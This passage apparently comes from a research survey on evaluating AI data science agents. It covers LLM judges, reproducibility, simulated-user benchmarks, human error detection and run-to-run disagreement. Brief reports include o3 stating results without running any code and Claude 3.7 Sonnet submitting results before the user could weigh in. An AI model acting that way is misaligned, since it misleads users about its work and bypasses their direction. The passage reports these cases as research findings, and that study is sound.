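The developers dropped Doubao-Seed-1.8. Much of its error came from marking too high, by 1.64 points on average. They averaged the marks from the other two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.1's marks were slightly too high and Claude Haiku 4.5's slightly too low, so their errors partly cancelled out. The combined mark differed from the human mark by only 0.36 points per task on average, and the two had a correlation of 0.87.

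This is good agreement, but people checked only one agent's output. Nobody knows how close the judges would be to people on the other 12 agents, whose reports may be longer, shorter or wrong in different ways. The developers acknowledge this and point out that the two judges ranked all 13 agents very similarly, with a correlation of 0.945. On single tasks, the judges' scores differed by 1.0 point on average, and by 1.4 points on the result mark. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes much of this noise, so the judges are considerably better at comparing models than at deciding whether a single report is good.

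According to the judges' instructions, a result as good as the reference should get 5 or 6, and only a much better one should get 9 or 10. In one of the developers' published examples, a task that involved counting image files, GPT-5.2's result matched the reference exactly, but the judge gave it 9.

The other example asks for a forecasting model trained on the first 5,000 readings from a wind turbine and tested on the next 15, which the question numbers 1,000 to 1,014. Those readings are inside the training data, so the question contradicts itself. The reference answer reports an error of 2.6%, while MiMo-V2-Flash reported 77%. The judge noted that the agent had used the readings the question specified, but still gave its result 2 out of 10, largely because it differed from the reference. Treating a reference answer as soft requires a judge that will question it. The judge also wrote that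 the code had not produced the reported figures, and then that it had calculated them correctly.

Other validation figures need similar care, because similar average marks don't establish that an LLM judge and a person rate the same reports highly. *StatABench* (2026) compares human and LLM marks on statistical reports. For one of the two agents tested, the average mark for practical value was 91 from the LLM judge and 87 from people, but Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. Kappa can be low simply because nearly all the marks are high.

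For the charts in DataSciBench, Zhang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.99 between GPT-4o-mini's marks and those of people. That figure means little, because any two lists of fairly high marks have a high cosine similarity. For example, the lists 9, 8, 7, 9, 8 and 6, 9, 9, 6, 8 have a similarity of 0.97. The correlations for individual criteria are more informative. They were 0.95 for meeting the user's needs and 0.86 for clarity, but 0.69 for factual accuracy, where an undetected error would do the most harm.

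LLM judges do better with specific yes-or-no criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 cases in which people had decided whether a piece of work met one criterion. The work was research reports and records of coding sessions, which resemble data science but are not the same. The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on met and unmet criteria, so a judge that marks every criterion as met gets 50%.

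| Work | Best judge | Its balanced accuracy | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Coding sessions | GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 90.5% |

The best judges are therefore about as accurate as a human annotator. At 95% accuracy, a judge would still get about one criterion wrong in the average DAComp rubric, which has 22. Peng and colleagues had also removed subjective or ambiguous criteria. Their result supports using LLM judges to check whether a report states its 90-day limit, but it is little evidence of whether they can tell a thoughtful discussion from an empty one.

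All the models tested in the study got worse at judging coding sessions when they had to check four or five criteria in one call, often by ten points or more. This supports Hughes and Alexander's decision to grade one category at a time. Taking a majority of three to five votes from the same judge helped, but further votes added little because they repeat the judge's consistent errors. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding sessions, so a second judge from another company would probably help more than a sixth vote from the first.

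### Self-preference

A judge may favour its own output or that of related models. This is an obvious worry in Hughes and Alexander's study, where the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, are both from Anthropic. They left Sonnet's own projects out of the main results and had GPT-5.2 mark the 40 student projects as well, and the two graders' marks had a correlation of 0.85. They add that even if Opus were only as good as its rivals from Google and OpenAI, it would still be at the level of a good undergraduate.

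The check on student projects is useful, but it can't detect self-preference because no model wrote those projects. It also showed that GPT-5.2 was the stricter grader, giving the students an average of 20.3 points out of 45, compared with 25.4 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If GPT-5.2 marked the models lower by the same margin, Claude Opus 4.6 would drop from 38 points to about 33, or 73%, well below the 80% threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks are probably closer to the human standard, since Hughes and Alexander built the grader on it. Still, a ranking is safer than a claim that a model has passed 80%. A direct test would compare both graders' marks for the models' projects, but the paper gives only Claude Sonnet 4.5's, although it lists the cost of grading those projects with GPT-5.2 ($36.05).

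*DSAEval* allows a better test, because its two judges come from rival companies and it reports their marks for every model.

| Model tested | Mark from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mark from GPT-5.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.95 | 8.39 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.45 | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.64 | 7.49 | 0.85 |
| Average of all 13 models | 6.85 | 7.43 | 0.58 |

Both judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fourth. GPT-5.1 scored every model higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but the gap was slightly smaller for GPT-5.2 than for the average model. GPT-5.1 was especially generous to GPT-5-nano, another OpenAI model, but it was just as generous to the two weakest models, which come from other companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have favoured Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, since the gap between the judges was 0.14 points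 smaller than average for that model, but an effect of that size wouldn't change which model came first. This is fairly strong evidence against a large self-preference in these two judges, though other judges may behave differently.

Newer evaluations differ in their choice of judges. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026) takes the median mark of three judges from different companies, so one biased judge can't decide the score alone. In *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 both does the work and grades it, with human ratings as a check on 55 test cases. *RubricAtlas* (2026) uses judges from DeepSeek and OpenAI to grade research reports, but its authors concede that this can't rule out bias towards related models.

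### Length, charts and what users prefer

Judges may also reward length for its own sake. Hughes and Alexander tell judges to ignore wordiness, but they don't report whether this works. A longer report may also deserve a higher mark because it contains more analysis. To test whether length alone raises the mark, an evaluator could pad a report with sentences that add nothing and grade it again.

Sun and colleagues had three LLM judges choose between analyses in 500 of the pairs that users had voted on. Users picked the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, compared with an average of 57.6% for the judges. For reports with more figures, the shares were 69.7% and 56.7%. Users and judges differed by only 2.9 points in how often they chose the report with more words. The judges favoured analyses with many tool calls and generated files more than users did. This evidence suggests that replacing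 the judges with users would strengthen the preference for long reports.

Each judge agreed with the users on 66–67% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. The judges' rankings of the models correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64. This is much weaker than the agreement in DSAEval, probably because the people had different tasks. The doctoral students scored reasoning, code and result, as the judges did. The users had asked their own questions and could prefer a report for any reason. Agreement with experts can therefore show that a judge applies a rubric properly, but the rubric may still leave out things that users care about.

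But users aren't always the better guide. In 37 of the pairs, all three judges thought that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68–78% of these cases, and the users chose it in only 40.5%. In one comparison, the report with weaker charts handled incomplete survival times properly and didn't treat a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same. All three judges preferred it, but the user chose the other report. These cases can't prove that the users were wrong, because the judges decided which report was more correct. But users who can't easily check the statistics have little choice except to rely on what they can easily see, which favors good charts over a sound method.

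## The case for measuring usability to the analyst

If people judge a report by its charts because they can't check its statistics, one remedy is to make analyses easier to check. Supporters of measuring usability argue that even an accurate analysis is of little use to someone who can't run, follow, check or correct it. If the marketing manager at the kitchenware shop asks whether the 15% fall includes the cafés and the analyst can't find out, the analyst will probably have to redo the work.

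Researchers have no agreed definition of usability for data science agents, but existing evaluations measure at least four parts of it.

| Part | In the shop's case | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs elsewhere | The notebook works on the analyst's laptop as well as in the agent's sandbox | Run it on a second machine |
| A workflow that someone else can reproduce | A colleague follows the described steps and also gets 15% | Give only the description to another person or model and compare the results |
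| Turns and corrections | The analyst has to tell the agent twice to remove cancelled orders | Count messages, edits and minutes |
| Errors caught | She notices that the agent counted some customers twice | Use reports with known errors and count how many she finds |

The first part is the easiest to test, and Ni and colleagues' score already includes it. But code that runs on any machine may still not do what the user meant. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLM Generated Code for Exploratory Visual Analysis* (2024) examined ten pieces of code a chatbot had written for people exploring the Titanic's passenger list. One person asked which decks the different classes were on. The data have no column for decks, so the model made one from the first letter of each cabin number. This was a sensible choice, but a user who doesn't know how the ship numbered its cabins can't judge it, and may not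 notice that the model made a choice.

The study proposes testing whether such code works, whether it matches what the user meant, whether it suits the field, and whether the user likes it and can adapt it. Unit tests cover only the first. The study also cites earlier research in which people preferred code that was easy to modify over code that passed its tests. This preference is reasonable if the user notices that the code needs repairing and the repair takes a minute.

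### Reproducing an analysis from its description

*An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents AIRepr, a test for the second part that uses two models. The analyst model gets a question and the data, and produces a workflow (a description of its steps in words), code and a conclusion. The inspector model gets only the workflow and a little context, such as the file names, and writes its own code. The workflow is reproducible if both pieces of code give the same result, even if the code itself differs.

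Suppose the analyst model's workflow for the shop is to remove cancelled orders, keep only orders from returning customers, and compare March to May with the same months a year earlier. The model's code also drops the trade accounts, a step missing from the workflow. This code gives a rise in orders of about 1%, from 9,000 to 9,100, while the inspector model's code keeps the trade accounts and gives a fall of 15%. The mismatch reveals a choice that the shop's analyst could otherwise have found only by reading the code.

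An agent can pass this test without being consistent. It could include the cafés on Monday and leave them out on Tuesday, and still describe both analyses well enough for someone else to reproduce them.

Zeng and colleagues tested five models on 1,032 questions from three existing benchmarks. DiscoveryBench (239 questions) has multi-step problems from real research, QRData (393) tests statistical and causal reasoning, and StatQA (400) covers standard statistical methods. GPT-4o was the inspector throughout. A human expert rechecked 150 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.7% of them, though all 150 were verdicts on GPT-4o's own analyses.

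These are the results for DiscoveryBench, the hardest of the three, with a basic prompt to think step by step. The last column leaves out analyses whose code didn't run.

| Analyst | Reproducible workflows | Accuracy when reproducible | Accuracy when not |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 55.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 39.2% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 42.7% | 42.2% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.9% | 61.4% | 27.2% |
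| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.3% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Two human experts | 66.5% | 71.1% | 57.5% |

Reproducible analyses were usually more accurate. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 47% for reproducible analyses and 28% for irreproducible ones on DiscoveryBench, 62% and 56% on QRData, and 84% and 77% on StatQA. The exception was o3-mini, the most reproducible model. Its two groups of analyses were almost equally accurate on DiscoveryBench, and on QRData its irreproducible analyses were more accurate (66%, compared with 58%).

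Zeng and colleagues conclude that reproducibility improves accuracy, but question difficulty could explain much of the pattern. A question that takes only two steps is easier both to answer and to describe. In the table, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest reproducible workflows and the highest accuracy on them, as one would expect if only their workflows for the easiest questions were reproducible. Reproducibility is also a poor guide to which model is more accurate. On StatQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest reproducibility of the five models and the highest accuracy.

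The same study includes a better test of cause and effect. Under one version of the prompt, the analyst model had to redo its work when a workflow failed the inspection. Across all three datasets, this raised reproducibility by 12.2 percentage points but accuracy by only 1.5, which is too little to rule out chance. On the questions the model redid, accuracy rose by about 4 points. That gain was statistically significant, but some of it may come from having a second try. Reproducibility therefore seems worth measuring for its own sake, but not as a substitute for accuracy.

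Zeng and colleagues intend people to read the workflow instead of the code once the inspector has confirmed that the two match. This would save time, but the researchers acknowledge that the two models can make the same mistake. For example, if the workflow says to join the orders to a customer list that contains duplicates, both models will get the same inflated count. A workflow that repeated the code line by line would also pass the inspector's check, but it would be no easier to read. The researchers didn't test whether people find more errors by reading workflows.

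The two human experts spent about 240 hours on the DiscoveryBench questions, roughly an hour per question. A third of their workflows failed the inspection, so either the test is demanding or GPT-4o misread some good descriptions. With the inspector's feedback, o3-mini passed 71.6% of the time, more often than the experts, but its answers were less than half as accurate as theirs.

### Scoring a conversation

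A good workflow lets the analyst see what the agent did, but only after the agent has finished. Settling a misunderstanding earlier would often take less work, but it requires a conversation between the analyst and the agent. Testing with real users is expensive, so some benchmarks use a language model to play the user.

The difficulty is that a simulated user could give the wrong information. If it invents a definition that differs from the one behind the reference answer, an agent that follows it will be marked wrong. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, solve this problem by giving the simulated user some code. Their benchmark, ConDABench, works in three steps:

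1. A model reads a published article about a public dataset and extracts a question and its answer.
2. A second model, which can't see the answer, writes code for the question. A reviewer model that knows the answer sends back hints until the code's output supports it.
3. GPT-4o plays the user. It has the question, the data and the code, but not the answer. It uses the code to answer the agent's questions, and its instructions are to volunteer nothing else.

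In one example, the question is how budget and ratings are related for low-budget horror films, and the reference answer is a correlation of −0.1259. The question doesn't define "low-budget". If the agent asks, the simulated user finds in the code that it means less than $1 million. If the agent guesses a different limit and gives a final answer, the conversation ends and the answer will probably be wrong.

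ConDABench has 1,420 questions drawn from 338 articles. Human experts checked 275 of them and found 92.7% needed no correction. One weakness is that the second model may find a limit like the $1 million by trying values until the result matches, so the article's author may have used a different one. An agent that chooses another sensible limit and states it clearly is still marked wrong.

The benchmark scores the answer and the conversation separately. GPT-4o judges the answer, and its verdicts matched human judgments in 88.1% of cases. It also rates the conversation on three good signs (asking for clarification, explaining the steps and offering a meaningful conclusion) and three bad ones (repetition, ignoring an instruction and unnecessary work). A statistical model fitted to human judgments then combines the six ratings into a single verdict of good or bad.

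The best model, o3, scored 8.6 points higher than the next-best combination of model and software, but it scored only 54.4% on the 103 questions for which the code had taken at least three rounds to write. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 did about as well as the leading reasoning models but needed considerably longer conversations. In general, newer models solved more problems with fewer exchanges. Dutta and colleagues take this as a sign that models are getting better at working alone but not necessarily at collaborating. The shop's analyst would welcome fewer questions if the agent had found the answers in her files, but not if it had guessed them.

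In *IDA-Bench*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), the simulated user directs the analysis. The researchers selected 25 recent Kaggle notebooks, all of which build a predictive model. They turned each notebook's steps and its author's decisions into instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the user and gives them a few at a time, while the agent writes and runs the code. The agent succeeds if its final predictions are at least as good as the notebook's. The conversation affects the score only through those predictions.

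| Agent | Valid final file | Matched or beat the notebook | Average turns with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 40% | 18.2 |
| o4-mini | 96% | 40% | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 40% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 24% | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 12% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12% | 4% | 9.7 |

Three agents succeeded on ten of the 25 tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than three times as many turns as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An accuracy score doesn't show this difference, but an analyst would notice it. Fewer turns aren't always better, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often went ahead without following instructions, and once submitted its results before the user could suggest improvements. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly asked the user to confirm its next step, and sometimes failed because it reached the 30-turn limit.

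o3 came first on ConDABench but, surprisingly, last here. It rarely produced a valid file, and in some runs it reported results without running any code. All these models now have successors, but the reversal suggests that neither benchmark alone is enough to decide which agent is best to work with.

### How analysts spend their time

Studies of real users can measure effort directly. In an early one, led by Bhavya Chopra at Microsoft, researchers observed 14 professional data scientists using ChatGPT and surveyed another 114. *Can ChatGPT do data science?* (Henley, 2024), a summary by one of the study's co-authors, reports that participants spent 64% of their time preparing prompts, 27% adapting the code and only 9% checking it. All 14 ran into assumptions that ChatGPT hadn't stated, for example about time formats or outliers, and some used code that concealed a problem in the data.

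ChatGPT had no access to files in that study, so participants had to describe their data or paste in whatever it needed. Agents now open files themselves, so the 64% is probably out of date. Checking an agent's work can still take a lot of effort. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use the agent Claude Science on their own tissue images. Eight had difficulty following what the agent was doing as it worked. None of the 75 charts and images it produced were interactive, and four participants switched to a familiar image viewer to check the data or results. One of the four didn't get a working view until 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

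Usability also depends on the user. Hugie and colleagues describe a study of 22 analysts by Gu and colleagues. Analysts who were comfortable with code read it, while others preferred explanations in words or went back to the original data. So a notebook that suits the shop's analyst might be useless to the manager.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, ran a controlled experiment in which fifteen people each directed an agent through two prediction tasks, such as finding customers who were likely to cancel a subscription, with 30 minutes for each task. Five saw the agent's raw logs. Five used DiLLS, an existing tool that summarises the logs, to which the researchers added warnings about suspicious steps. The other five used MUSE, which gives similar warnings and also lets people question, check or revise individual steps. The researchers inspected the finished work for mistakes.

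| Interface | Tasks completed correctly | Average time | Warnings fixed | Average confidence in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | 5 of 10 | 26.2 minutes | No warnings shown | 4.2 |
| DiLLS | 9 of 10 | 18.6 minutes | 4 of 39 | 2.6 |
| MUSE | 9 of 10 | 17.0 minutes | 14 of 36 | 5.8 |

All three groups used the same agent, so a benchmark that tested only the agent would have missed these differences. Participants using MUSE were significantly faster than those using the raw logs, but not significantly faster than those using DiLLS. Each group had five people, so a few skilled participants could change the averages a lot. All seven failures came at the 30-minute limit, which suggests that people ran out of time rather than accepted bad work.

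The confidence ratings are a good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys. People who used the raw logs were more confident than those who used DiLLS, although they completed about half as many tasks.

Even with MUSE, people left most warnings unresolved. More than half of all warnings concerned assumptions about the data that the agent hadn't checked. Participants mostly acted on warnings with an obvious fix, such as testing a model on more than one split of the data, and seldom on those that required knowledge of the subject. In the shop's case, they might have fixed the test but not asked whether the customer list included cafés. That is unfortunate, because the analyst can supply knowledge of the business that the agent lacks.

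### Whether people catch the errors

Mistakes can be easy to miss in a well-written report. Evkaya and de Carvalho (2024), in *Using ChatGPT for Data Science Analyses*, had ChatGPT chart the correlations between laptop prices and other features. The chart gave 0.68 for price and memory, but the text below it said 0.74. A careful reader could spot the mismatch. Other errors can't be detected from the report alone. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) gives the example of an analysis that finds a jump in pupils' reading results because the test's scale changed in 2023. The arithmetic is right and the report includes all the usual statistics, so a reader who doesn't know about the new scale has no reason to doubt the result.

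Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well business users catch errors by showing ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television maker's sales. The participants read plain-language explanations without seeing the code. Virk and Liu warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best. Even so, the group didn't reliably detect any of the flaws, and every participant missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

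Presentation made some difference to whether participants noticed mistakes. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, with new participants, eight of nine noticed when the explanation was divided into clear steps, but only four of nine did when each step also listed two alternative methods. On other tasks, the alternatives seemed to help. The groups were small, and the analyses came from Llama 3.1, an old model. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones easier for a marketing manager to find.

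Experts can miss errors too. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science article and look for coding errors, using the original data and code. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT lead reproduced 37%. The teams without AI also found significantly more of the major errors than the assisted teams did. The experiment took place in 2024, and current agents would do far better on their own. The result for assisted teams is less likely to be out of date, because it depends on how carefully people check as well as on how good the model is.

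Misplaced trust is one possible explanation. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested it on reviewers, apparently language models rather than people, who checked drafts for wrong figures. When they knew that the drafter's true error rate was 30%, all of them looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. When the researchers told them the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no checking, and 22.5% of the drafts reached the client with a wrong figure. Trusting the drafter too much saved 21 minutes per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of later work, assuming each missed error takes ten hours to fix. A usability score that measured only the time spent reviewing a draft would have ranked the careless reviews above the careful ones.

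People are also poor judges of how much time they save. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Evaluators therefore need to time the work and count the errors users miss, as well as ask users what they thought.

### Simulated users and slow studies

Critics of interactive benchmarks can fairly object that simulated users are easier to work with than real ones. On ConDABench, the user always has a precise definition ready and never changes their mind. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they left out such changes, along with vague requests for "some insights". Li, Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real users can be unpredictable or unsure of their goals. For example, the marketing manager may not know whether she cares about the cafés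 until she sees the figures with and without them.

Scores from these benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well an agent would work with her. They can still reveal serious problems, because an agent that fails to get a definition from a user who has one ready is unlikely to do better with a manager who doesn't.

Human studies are slow, expensive and usually small. Brodeur and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 and published it in 2026, by which time better models had replaced the ones they tested. To reduce this problem, evaluators can use programs and inspector models each time a new model comes out to test whether code runs elsewhere and whether a workflow is reproducible. They can then focus human studies on how people find errors, which probably changes more slowly.

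The most direct way to study this is to plant known errors in otherwise sound reports and record how many of them readers find and how long they take. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, as *Counting the Bandages* warns. But natural errors can be too rare to study. The model that wrote the drafts in that experiment made none in 140 attempts.

Developers could also make agents stop when something looks wrong, so that less depends on the reader. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a system called RADAR that checks an agent's steps as it works. In one case, RADAR blocked a join between two tables because the agent hadn't specified which column to match on, and the agent then found another method. On three benchmarks, RADAR raised scores and reduced the number of silent errors. A similar check could stop the shop's agent from counting customers twice, but the agent would still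 have to ask the manager whether she wanted the cafés included.

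## Whether disagreement between runs is an error

If the agent includes the cafés on Monday and leaves them out on Tuesday, the kitchenware shop's orders from returning customers fall 15% in one report and rise 1% in the other. An instability score or pass^k would penalize the agent for this difference, although both reports are defensible.

Supporters of consistency scores want the same request to produce the same answer. Critics reply that experts with the same data often disagree, so different results may reflect how open the question is rather than an error.

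### How far experts disagree

The best-known evidence comes from *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), in which Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, as Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE*. At 0.89, the odds of a red card are 11% lower for dark-skinned players, and at 2.93 they are nearly three times as high.

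In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. No two teams made the same major decisions or got the same set of results. Breznau and colleagues tried to record every decision, but the recorded decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variance in the results. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) argues that such disagreement arises because theories rarely restrict how researchers analyse the data, so equally justifiable choices can lead to different results.

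The comparison with agents is limited because these studies compared different people, while a consistency test repeats one model under the same settings. The closest human equivalent would be one analyst who does the work twice and can't remember the first attempt. If the shop's analyst included the cafés on Monday and left them out on Tuesday for no reason, the manager would rightly complain, even though each report was defensible. Human disagreement is good evidence that a question can have several acceptable answers, but an agent still shouldn't switch between them without explanation.

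### One task, 480 attempts

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested how much language models vary on a routine task, using records of 3,718 public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. Each model had to combine 12 yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, run a regression on the rates and draw a chart. The instructions resembled a manager's request to a junior analyst and left some details open.

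The researchers tried six models at four temperatures. They gave the instructions either all at once or one step at a time, and made ten attempts with each combination, for a total of 480. They assessed four things:

- completion: whether the code runs and produces the expected files
- concordance: whether the output exactly matches a human analyst's
- validity: whether the output has the right columns, data types and ranges
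- consistency: the share of the ten attempts that match the most common output.

Validity was high almost everywhere, but the other three measures varied. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt when it got all the instructions at once, but none when it got them step by step, because it mishandled a file path at the second step every time. Even at temperature zero, repeated attempts didn't always give the same results.

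Concordance was lowest for identifying reappointments and calculating the rates, partly because the results depended on how the code sorted the records. The model had to sort them and mark every repeat of the same person, post and organisation as a reappointment. Suppose someone has two records for the same post in one year, and only one is already marked as a reappointment. If the marked record comes first, the code also marks the other and counts two reappointments. If the unmarked record comes first, it stays unmarked and the code counts only one.

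Another cause was missing values. About 1.5% of the records have no organisation, and some scripts dropped them while others kept them.

Decisions like these split the regression estimates into distinct clusters, with slopes that differed in size and even in sign. The clusters suggest that the models took a few different approaches, since small random errors would more likely scatter the estimates around one value. Most attempts found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion.

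Cui and Alexander don't call results wrong for differing from the human's. That seems fair for the missing values, since an expert could defend either dropping those records or keeping them as a separate group. It is harder to defend letting the order of tied records determine the reappointment rate. The models had no chance to inspect their output and revise the code, so agents that can do this may vary less.

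### Mistakes, random sampling and defensible choices

Runs can differ for three reasons:

- Mistakes: the agent does something that no competent expert would accept, such as counting cancelled orders as sales.
- Random sampling: because of the random choice of tokens, or random numbers in the code, two runs with the same method differ in wording or in the last digit of a figure.
- Defensible choices: the request leaves something open, and the runs settle it in different acceptable ways.

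The sources of disagreement between runs overlap, because random sampling also affects which runs make a mistake and which choice each run makes. Treating sampling as a separate source is useful only when the runs have no substantive differences.

Suppose the agent answers the manager's question four times. In the first two runs, it adds a margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples from the orders.

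| Run | What the agent did | Change in orders | Why it differs from run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counted all returning customers | Fell 15% (12.7% to 17.2%) | – |
| 2 | Did the same with new random numbers | Fell 15% (12.8% to 17.3%) | Random sampling |
| 3 | Left in 240 cancelled orders from the first spring and 690 from the second | Fell 11% | Mistake |
| 4 | Counted households only | Rose 1% | Defensible choice |

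Run 3's result is wrong and run 4's is defensible, but run 3's result is closer to that of run 1. A score based only on the distance between results would therefore penalise the defensible choice more than the mistake.

An evaluator can separate the sources of disagreement by first defining the quantity to be estimated, which statisticians call the estimand. For the shop, it could be the change in completed orders from returning customers, including trade accounts such as the cafés. An agent that is given this definition and still leaves out the cafés has made a mistake. An auditor then reads the code from each run and rejects any run that counts cancelled orders. Rerunning a saved script with new random numbers shows how much of the remaining difference comes from those numbers.

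Any remaining disagreement comes from choices the definition didn't settle, such as whether two accounts at the same address belong to one returning customer.

Running the manager's original, loosely worded request is also useful, because the drop in the spread in answers between it and the precise version shows how much of the disagreement came from the wording.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents independently test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. For the hypothesis about the trend in trading volume, the typical agent that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while the typical agent that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both results can be right because the share price also changed.

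The middle half of all the volume estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points, but only 0.11 to 0.25 points among agents that used the same measure. Nearly all the spread therefore came from a defensible choice of measure, and little of it from mistakes or random sampling. The estimates of market efficiency were harder to separate this way. Their middle half spanned 2.43 points overall and still spanned 1.45 to 2.73 points among agents that made the same choice on the most influential question.

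### Opposite conclusions after an audit

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed the estimand and audited the runs. They fixed the estimand because two analysts could otherwise appear to disagree when they had estimated different quantities, such as an odds ratio and a difference in probability.

| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| The soccer data | Referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players | Difference in the probability of a red card |
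| A trial with programmers | AI tools make programming tasks take longer | Ratio of average times with and without AI |
| US election surveys | People who watch more TV news have policy positions closer to their stated ideology | Regression coefficient for TV news |

Four models analysed each dataset under five personas, which are instructions about the attitude to take. Three of these were to be neutral, to doubt the hypothesis and to believe it. The other two were to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the stronger version made this the agent's main goal.

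Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the AI audit. The failure rate was 21–23% for the first three personas but 53% and 57% for the two that searched for support. Even among the runs that passed, some supported the hypothesis and others did not. On the election surveys, their estimates ranged from negative to positive.

With the strongest support-seeking persona, the agent declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than with the doubting persona, depending on the dataset. The audit narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Many of these analyses would look acceptable on their own, but the agent had chosen them for their results. This kind of spread is evidence that a prompt can steer the agent, and evaluators should measure it separately from consistency under one prompt.

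An opinion alone had much less effect. The personas that believed the hypothesis and those that doubted it differed only modestly. Two other studies have conflicting results on whether an opinion in the prompt can change an agent's estimates.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. On the immigration question, the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Similar gaps appeared with a fixed estimand. The gap between agents was close to zero in the first round and grew as they saw more results.

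*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also used the immigration data and ran two agents 20 times each. An anti-immigration opinion changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their conclusions. The findings may differ because Miao and colleagues' agents had to pick one result from 100, which gives an opinion more opportunity to affect the outcome. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models and prompts.

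Alizadeh and colleagues also found that when the prompt told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed about the same, but the share of runs that declared support rose from 10% to 90%. A score that compared only the estimates would miss this change in conclusions. In the shop's case, every run could report that orders fell 15%, while some called the drop a crisis and others called it a normal fluctuation.

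### Agreement from habit or imitation

High consistency can also come from a model's tendency to favor one method. Researchers accept both autocorrelation and the variance ratio as measures of market efficiency, but 87% of Gao and Xiao's agents running on Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation, and all those running on Claude Opus used the variance ratio.

In a follow-up test, OpenAI's Codex agents also strongly favored one measure of trading volume, with 34 of 35 using shares. The middle half of their estimates covered 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Codex would therefore get a much better consistency score on this question, but only because its agents nearly always chose the same one of two valid measures.

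Gao and Xiao then tested whether agents could reach agreement. Other agents first gave each agent a written review of its report. Afterwards, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the overall spread hardly changed.

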